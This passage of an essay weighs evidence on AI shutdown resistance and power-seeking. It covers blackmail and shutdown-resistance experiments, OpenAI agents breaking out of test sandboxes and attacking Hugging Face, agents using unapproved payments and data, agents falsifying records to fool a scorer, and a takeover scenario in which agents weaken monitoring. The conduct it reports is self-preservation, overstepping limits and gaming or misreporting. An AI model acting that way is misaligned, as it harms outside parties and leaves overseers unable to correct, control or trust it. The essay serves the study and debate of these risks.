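The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. As Thorstad (2026) describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

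Those rates come from a scenario designed to produce blackmail. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that researchers in such experiments removed every ethically acceptable way out or announced an imminent shutdown, and that Anthropic had not seen this blackmail in practice. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adds that the models sometimes reasoned about the good of the organisation rather than their own survival. A model might simply have been solving the problem it was given, since a harmful act was the only way to preserve the goal.

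Coercion has also occurred outside the laboratory. Anthropic (2026) cites a case in which a volunteer on a software project rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. One case can't show how often this happens.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested shutdown more directly. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

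The controls changed this result considerably. When the instructions told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to comply even if this interrupted the task, but fell to 2% when it was told that this instruction took priority over every other. A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models how to shut themselves down, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told them that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model bent on survival should have resisted more when given that reason, so unclear instructions explain most of these results better than a drive to survive does.

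### OpenAI's disclosures

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when agents got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says no human directed these actions. Each agent was supposed to work alone on difficult security puzzles. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 of them found an unapproved way to communicate, and that within four hours they had a general method of cheating.

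One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra (2026), writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They could already produce the right answers, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had found those answers. Most were looking for information about the scorer so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

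OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 puzzles, but these made up 93% of the puzzles the agents discussed with each other. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise infrastructure with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold, so the behaviour depends heavily on the setting as well as the model.

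*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 such incidents by 16 October. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its request. In another, an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. Both agents went ahead after questioning in their written reasoning whether they should.

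These reports don't give a rate, because OpenAI did not publish its total number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts of the company's own models found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems and nothing else as severe. But Anthropic looked further at only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed enough sign of internet access. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests designed to elicit misbehaviour and still lists 24 incidents. METR believes most of these incidents happened in real use, but all 24 come from material that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish.

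### Four explanations

Ambiguous instructions explain much of the behaviour in the shutdown study. They may also explain part of what happened in Anthropic's four cases, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, although a mistake had connected it. They don't explain the attack on Hugging Face, where one agent wrote that the action was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its own models' behaviour partly to confusion but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

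The model may also be role-playing, continuing a story whose plot calls for a scheming machine. The blackmail scenario, with its affair and its deadline, reads like such a story. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test for this. The model sees performance figures for an existing system and a possible replacement and recommends one of them, once in the role of the existing system, once as the replacement and once as a neutral judge. If it recommends a better-performing replacement as the judge but recommends keeping the existing system when playing that system, the role has changed its answer. That result would not show whether the model would protect itself without an assigned role.

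The third explanation is over-persistence, in which the agent has no goal beyond its task but won't give up on it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It tested ten models on seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because the budget has run short. The agent can request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

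Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed the conditions one at a time, with 210 runs of each:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| Same, but the task is described as critical | 1.9% |
| Rules are vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

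The agents took the shortcut most often when it was the only way to finish, and hardly ever when it was useless. Both results fit the coffee calculation, in which the robot's reason to disable its switch depends on what it would gain. Even when the official procedure was blocked, agents followed the rules in more than four-fifths of runs. GPT-5.5, for example, reported the budget shortfall and left the task unfinished. Stressing the task's importance made no difference, but the study tested this only when the official procedure worked, so the agents had little to gain from breaking a rule.

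In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, shortcuts fell from 13 in 18 runs to 4 when the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck. A reminder of the policy worked equally well. OpenAI also says its agents rarely gave up, and it now rewards models for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

Persistence is the coffee robot's only fault, so over-persistence isn't a harmless explanation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also resemble Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps gathering resources to recheck its count. The agents had their answers but kept working for days because they weren't sure the answers would be accepted. However, persistence doesn't give an agent a goal that outlasts its task, which the more extreme versions of the classic argument require.

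The remaining explanation is that training gave the models more general goals or habits. Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, thinks OpenAI's scoring programs rewarded cheating they did not detect, which made the models more likely to cheat again. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible. A commenter on Cotra's essay preferred the simpler explanation that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, but that doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own puzzles to help the group. OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to training in which agents were supposed to cooperate, and that training may also explain the helpfulness.

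A fixed-objective agent would not have behaved like this either. Some agents read the messages, called the activity unethical and left. One had stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then resumed when another agent posted "GO". Other agents could easily change these agents' aims.

To show that a model has a lasting goal, researchers would need to find the same behaviour across unrelated tasks, including some where it doesn't help. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a study of models trained with automatically checked rewards, argues that outputs alone can't establish an internal goal and that researchers have to look inside the model. In the published accounts, nobody has done this for the Hugging Face agents, and several explanations of their behaviour may be true at once.

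### Who has changed their mind

Few sceptics have publicly changed their minds and given reasons. The clearest case is Fernando Borretti, who blogs about software and technology but is not an AI researcher. In *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026), he explains how he went from optimism about AI to extreme concern. He had assumed that there would always be some demand for human work. He came to fear that a state would have no reason to support people it didn't need, and that those people could no longer put pressure on it by withholding their labour. This part of his case doesn't depend on the classic argument, because it would hold even if every machine obeyed its owner.

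Thorstad is the most useful example of a sceptic whose view did not change, because he discusses the experiments in detail. He accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will. But he denies that this gives us much reason to expect a system to resist when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The shutdown study involved one task and no significant harm, most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from one model, and the DeepMind team removed that resistance with better explanations. He wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, which caused harm and involved more than one model.

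Jerry Kaplan, a veteran of the AI field, still thought the "doomers" were wrong after the attack. He said so in an October interview about what the incidents did and didn't show (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*).

Other critics raise different objections. LeCun now blames badly designed test environments. Two journalists responded to the alarm of September 2026 by arguing about priorities. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of an apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons. Neither journalist's objection depends on how agents behave, so incidents are unlikely to change either.

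Cotra was already concerned about AI risk, and the attack alarmed her because she found it far more severe than expected. Evidence like this may widen the gap between sceptics and people who are already concerned, as Blake's and Yael's answers in the 2023 study suggested.

### The conditions sceptics set in 2023

AI has almost certainly solved a famous mathematical problem, one of the events that sceptics in the 2023 study considered. But the median sceptic had expected this to make hardly any difference to the risk.

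It is arguable whether two other conditions have been met. The first was four peer-reviewed examples of AI pursuing convergent sub-goals. Experimenters have reported plenty of candidates, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their own results don't by themselves confirm instrumental convergence, and a strict judge might reject other studies for the same reason. The second was that developers would disable an expensive system after it sought power. OpenAI locked away the model behind the attack and put its largest planned training run on hold, but this counts only if agents that seize access in order to pass a test are seeking power. Even if both conditions have been met, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.2% or less.

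The median estimate would have risen to 1% if AI had been found able to copy itself, gain resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. Agents did gain access to outside computers, but neither OpenAI nor Cotra reports that they could do all three. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within six months, which implies that they can't do even that yet. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence on self-replication as "speculative", because one study suggests that AI can do it and another suggests that it can't. Their review covers systems released up to mid-2025, so it can't show what the latest ones can do.

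By their own estimates, these sceptics have had little reason to change their minds. But events have counted against one of their reassurances. Gus expected people to respond to evidence of power-seeking by not trusting AI to act as an agent. OpenAI has responded with stronger containment, closer monitoring and new training, and it is still building agents.

### From sub-goals to catastrophe

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* distinguishes between a system's tendency to protect itself and its ability to do so effectively. The laboratory studies mostly concern the tendency. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence of ability too, since the agents defeated the security of two companies. It is weaker evidence that they would resist being switched off. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, and its account describes no attempt by the agents to prevent this. The agents also got in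 each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause.

Cotra nevertheless considers the incident "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. In Cotra's scenario, agents establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring and recruit newer models. The company hands over more of its work until the agents control it, and by then governments and armies may depend on the same systems. The July incident makes the first step more believable, but the later steps require people to keep failing to notice or respond, which is premise 5.

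On that premise, the incident supports both sides. OpenAI says its existing monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests, so an ordinary precaution might have been enough. But it wasn't running, and staff who saw early signs in late May didn't grasp their significance. Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their actions to fool the automatic scorer, though Cotra points out that they were hardly trying to hide from people.

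Thorstad would want evidence that agents resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. He may never get it from an experiment because, as Uuk and colleagues explain, researchers can't responsibly test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. The evidence would therefore stay weak even if the danger were real.
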